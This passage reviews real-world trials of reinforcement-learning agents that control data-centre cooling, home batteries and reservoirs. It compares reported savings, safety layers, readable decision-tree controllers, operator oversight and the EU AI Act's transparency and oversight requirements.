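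Luo and colleagues tested their agent for three months at each of two sites, switching daily between it and Trane's existing rules. They discarded data from the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used 9% less energy than the rules at a university and 13% less at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Two other data-centre projects followed. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an agent that has set the airflow at a pilot site since 2021. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained an agent on recorded data instead of a simulator and ran it in a commercial data centre.

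| Agent | Real operation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres | About 30% better cooling efficiency |
| Luo and colleagues | Two sites, three months each | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Meta | One pilot region since 2021 | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water |
| Zhan and colleagues | One data centre, 2,000 hours | 14–21% less cooling energy |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because Google compared its system with past operation, Luo and colleagues compared theirs with rules that Trane had just tuned, and Meta's larger figure covers only the supply fans.

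Agents have also run heating and hot water in real buildings. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier trials, including one in which an agent cut an office building's heating demand by 16.6% to 18.2% over three months. Agents have also controlled batteries in real trials, including Ruddick and colleagues' own experiment and the week-long test in Ghent by Karimi Madahi and colleagues.

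There is less evidence for grids. The real-world cases in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) include a gas-turbine controller and several building cooling systems, which are equipment connected to a grid rather than the grid itself. The reservoir agents of Xu and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues ran only in simulation, as did those in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management* (Campo Carrera and Udias, 2025), a study of a dam in Ecuador. The office battery agent in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* learned from real measurements but never controlled the battery.

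The record of reinforcement-learning agents controlling physical resources is best where the old controls can take over within minutes if the agent fails. It is poorest for reservoirs, where the effects of a mistake can last a season.

### Errors and missing data

Meta (2022) warns that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Zhan and colleagues compared methods in a separate test room, which they built with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because violating safety limits is unacceptable in a commercial data centre. Reservoir operators cannot recover water that has gone over the spillway.

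The failures researchers report from real trials are milder. In Ruddick and colleagues' experiment, a main circuit breaker blew and one battery stopped responding until somebody intervened. Both set testing back by days but did no lasting damage.

Zhan and colleagues' agent broke no safety limit in 2,000 hours. If violations occur independently, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 13 violations a year.

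Recorded data may also contain too little variety for an agent to learn from. Zhan and colleagues point out that a data centre's records cover a narrow range because they come from its existing controllers. Luo and colleagues found that many actions hardly varied in their data because the existing rules were fully deterministic. As a result, their network often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone. Its predictions fitted the records well, but the agent chose actions by comparing their predicted energy use, so a network that ignored the actions was useless for control.

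Ordinary accuracy measures had missed the fault. The researchers found it with sensitivity analysis, changing one action at a time with everything else fixed. They compared the predicted effect with the effect they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW) but less at 800 tons. They collected a few dozen such relationships and combined them into one score:

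score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

This score became the main criterion for deploying a new version. To improve the score, they cut the network's inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and let different predictions use different inputs. They also trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

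This is the best evidence from a real deployment that examining a network can matter, but the result depended heavily on knowing the right answers beforehand. The trials were too short to measure how much each change contributed to the savings, so it is unknown how much energy the sensitivity tests helped save.

The problem may be common. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved.

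### Simulators and real plants

Meta's agent trained in a physics-based simulator, starting from historical conditions, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification once the agent was in control. This is a counterexample to Zhan and colleagues' argument that policies trained in simulators can hardly be deployed in real data centres because the simulators are never accurate enough. The tasks differ in difficulty, though, because Meta's agent sets the supply airflow, while Zhan and colleagues' agent sets the fan speed and water valve of each cooling unit, or 22 settings in a room with 11 units.

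Campo Carrera and Udias used a neural network as the simulator for the Baba dam, which generates electricity and sends water to a larger reservoir. The simulated energy output had a correlation of 0.994 with the recorded output. But the comparison must include training data, because it covers about 78% of the period from 2015 to 2024 and they trained the network on 70% of the records from that period. Even a perfect match with past operation would not show that the simulator is accurate for a policy that runs the dam differently.

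Their agents did run it differently. Seven agents raised simulated earnings by 2.1% to 9.4%, and some reached similar results in different ways:

| Agent | Gain in earnings | Average level (m) | Turbine starts per day | Flow through gated spillway, compared with past operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past operation | – | 115.68 | 0.36 | – |
| M03 | 9.4% | 115.42 | 0.44 | −9% |
| M06 | 8.7% | 115.46 | 0.87 | +62% |
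| M07 | 8.5% | 115.83 | 0.71 | +37% |

If the simulator models the gated spillway incorrectly, M06's performance could suffer more than M03's. If frequent starts wear out the turbines faster than the reward function accounts for, M06 and M07 will both cost more than expected. Ordinary simulation records are enough to reveal these differences. Explaining the policies would help with the harder problem of predicting how each agent would respond to conditions that the simulator reproduces badly.

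### What operators saw

Operators of Google's first system could judge every recommendation before applying it. They told the developers that they had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that applying them took too much effort. Direct control saved operators this effort but also removed the human check on each action.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for the newer system. It rejects actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, and both the cloud software and the local controls check each action against safety limits. If the system breaks a limit, the plant switches smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can return to the old rules at any time. Gamble and Gao do not describe a display that explains individual actions.

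At the Trane sites, an operator had to flip a switch before the agent could take control. The old rules resumed automatically if the agent broke a limit by too much or failed to produce an action. The developers or Trane could also turn the agent off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

An operator's discomfort is an unreliable sign of a mistake, because an odd action may be correct. Luo and colleagues describe cases in which the agent set a chiller to 47°F although the limit for the water supply was 45°F. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor that defined the limit, so a setting of 47°F produced water at 45°F. An operator who didn't know this might reasonably have stopped the agent.

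That explanation also shows that if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting could make the water 2°F too warm until the agent adapted. Operators could not learn this from a log showing only that the limits were met.

The researchers worked this out themselves by analysing the agent's decisions. None of these deployments tested whether explanations help operators take over at the right moment, so that benefit is plausible but unproven.

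### Reasons for the people affected

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* argues that an agent's opacity impedes trust and adoption. The study did not measure trust, and the cooling deployments show that companies will adopt opaque agents if they are satisfied with the savings and safeguards.

The moral case for explanation does not depend on adoption. The Baba dam's river basin provides drinking water for more than eight million people and irrigates over 300,000 hectares. The agents' reward balances revenue against penalties for high water, spills and turbine starts. Campo Carrera and Udias acknowledge that this balance is subjective and that other weights could produce different policies.

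People downstream could fairly ask how much flood risk the operator accepted in exchange for revenue. The people who chose the agent's reward can answer much of this by describing the reward and their reasons for it, without analysing a network. Finding out whether the agent actually learned those priorities requires an explanation of its policy.

### Limits and safety layers

Many engineers would rather restrict an agent than explain it. A safety layer checks each proposed action and replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted one:

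safe action = the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies every limit

Suppose a house may draw at most 9.2 kW from the grid. Its appliances use 3 kW and the agent chooses to charge a car at 7.4 kW, for a total of 10.4 kW. If there is no sun and the home battery is empty, the layer reduces the car's charging to 6.2 kW. The layer can do this without any information about why the agent chose 7.4 kW.

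Some limits concern later effects, which the controller has to predict. Luo and colleagues trained ten networks and allowed an action only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

With a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.5°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3°F and fails if it is 0.8°F.

Ruddick and colleagues tested a safety layer on the electrical systems of four replica houses in Belgium, with real batteries and solar panels. Electric heaters imitated the demand of a household and a car charger. The researchers compared four controllers:

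- **Simple rules** store surplus solar power, use it when needed and charge the car immediately.
- **Model predictive control** forecasts demand and solar output, then calculates the cheapest schedule.
- **TreeC** uses decision trees that an algorithm has optimised in simulation.
- **Reinforcement learning** continues to learn while it runs the house.

Each controller moved to a different house every day, so that none benefited from better equipment. All four had the same safety layer, which checked their actions every five seconds. After excluding 19 days with faults, the researchers had 48 days of results:

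| Controller | Measured cost | Simulated cost | Energy above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | €171.7 | €166.6 | 408.4 Wh |
| TreeC | €171.7 | €169.9 | 27.1 Wh |
| Model predictive control | €172.8 | €157.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | €208.6 | 593.9 Wh |

With perfect forecasts, the cost would have been about €138 to €140, so all four left room for improvement.

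The agent's poor result does not show that reinforcement learning performs poorly in general. The agent had only 12 days in each house and was still trying out actions. Its reward also omitted the monthly charge for peak demand, which TreeC and predictive control took into account. The discount factor of 0.7 per quarter-hour may also have hurt it. A saving four hours later counts for only about 0.3% of an immediate one, so storing cheap power for the evening adds little to the agent's discounted reward.

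The safety layer let the agent learn on real equipment, but it did not keep any of the controllers entirely within the grid limit. At first it counted only active power, the part that does useful work, but the current through a circuit breaker also depends on reactive power. One house's main breaker blew before the researchers corrected this. The batteries also behaved in ways that the manufacturers had not documented. For instance, a battery that stopped discharging at 8% charge would not discharge again until it had charged above 10%. As a result, the layer sometimes relied on battery power that was not available.

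A constraint layer can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down correctly. Luo and colleagues' agent had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation but found it very hard to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action.

A series of permitted actions can also lead to a bad result. A drainage agent can respect every pump limit and still enter a storm with a full tank. Tests can catch this if they include a storm that exposes the problem, and an explanation of the agent's policy can help testers choose one. Such explanations are therefore useful alongside limits and tests, but they are a poor replacement for either.

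### Readable controllers from the start

Rudin's case for readable controllers goes further, because it removes the opaque policy altogether. TreeC is a practical test of this idea.

For each house, TreeC's search simulated a million candidate controllers on data from January to March and kept the best. It then pruned branches that made little difference to the cost. Ruddick and colleagues repeated this five times per house and used the best result. The first house's controller charges the home battery when the price is close to the day's minimum and otherwise stores and supplies solar power as the simple rules do. It charges the car quickly when the home battery is nearly full and more slowly at other times.

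TreeC matched the simple rules on cost and stayed closest to the grid limit. Both TreeC and the simple rules are readable, and both outperformed the opaque controller in this trial.

A bad policy still reached the equipment even though the tree was readable. In the third house, the tree charged the battery from midnight until 15:00. This may have suited the winter months in the training data, but in spring it meant buying power that the solar panels could have supplied later. The researchers discovered the problem after the experiment, when they noticed that TreeC's cost in that house was unusually far above the cost with perfect forecasts. They then found the cause by reading the tree. In simulation, replacing the tree's battery strategy in that house with the simple rules saved €10.5, enough to make TreeC cheaper overall than the simple rules.

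The doctoral thesis *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems* (Ruddick, 2026) revisits the experiment and attributes the gap between simulation and reality to unrepresentative training data for TreeC and unreliable live data for predictive control. It also finds that, averaged over Belgian homes, the savings from such controllers do not yet cover the cost and effort of installing them. Simple rules, which need little explanation, may therefore be the best choice for a household.

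The thesis also compares the methods on a small simulated grid with a solar plant, a wind farm and a storage unit. TreeC performed almost as well as predictive control with perfect forecasts. One reinforcement-learning algorithm did slightly better than TreeC, apart from a few outliers, and another did worse. The published drawing of the best trees omits branches that the controller used ten times or fewer. This makes the trees easier to read but hides the rare states that an operator may most need to check.

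The argument for readable controllers is weaker where an opaque agent brings a clear gain. At the Trane sites, the agent beat well-tuned rules by 9% and 13%. Luo and colleagues did not compare it with an optimised decision tree, so it is unknown how much of the gain a readable controller could have achieved.

Even a readable controller can make mistakes when its data are wrong. In one house, a meter fault put the solar measurements in the wrong order, so predictive control forecast 300 to 400 watts of solar power around midnight. It charged the car too fast and raised the peak charge. Investigators should test how a controller responds to physically impossible states like this one, because sensor faults can produce them, but should leave them out of averages that describe normal operation.

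### False confidence

A convincing explanation may persuade an operator to leave a failing agent in control. People are often confident in wrong conclusions they draw from explanations, as Towers and colleagues found with saliency maps. In a physical system, an explanation can do harm even if it reduces the total number of mistakes.

Suppose that, without explanations, operators interrupt an agent unnecessarily 50 times a year and fail to stop two dangerous actions. With explanations, they interrupt it unnecessarily 20 times but miss four dangerous actions. Total errors fall from 52 to 24. But if an unnecessary interruption does 1 unit of harm and a missed dangerous action does 100, the annual harm rises from 250 units to 420.

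A study of operators should therefore count the two kinds of error separately. Automatic limits should also stay in force whatever the explanation suggests, so that an operator persuaded by a wrong explanation cannot switch them off.

### What EU law requires

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act of 2024 include AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, these components protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure.

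Many storage agents may therefore fall outside this category. An agent that trades power from a home battery is probably not a safety component, but a system that shuts down an overheating grid battery is more likely to be one. A reservoir agent that earns revenue and also limits flooding is harder to classify.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, include information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of failure, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Other articles require risk management, technical documentation and automatic logs.

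These articles don't require a policy map, Shapley values or a decision tree, and an operator might satisfy them with clear documentation, tested limits, useful alarms and a stop button. But if staff could not interpret the agent's output without an explanation, the operator would have to provide one or choose a different controller.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions that significantly affect them, but it excludes systems in the critical-infrastructure category. A resident whose street floods therefore cannot use it to demand the reasons for a drainage agent's actions. The Act gives more support to the claim that operators must know when to take over than to the claim that affected people are owed reasons.

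Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, which led to the 2026 amendments. Papers that describe the duties as already in force may be relying on the original timetable, so operators should check the date in the amended Act.
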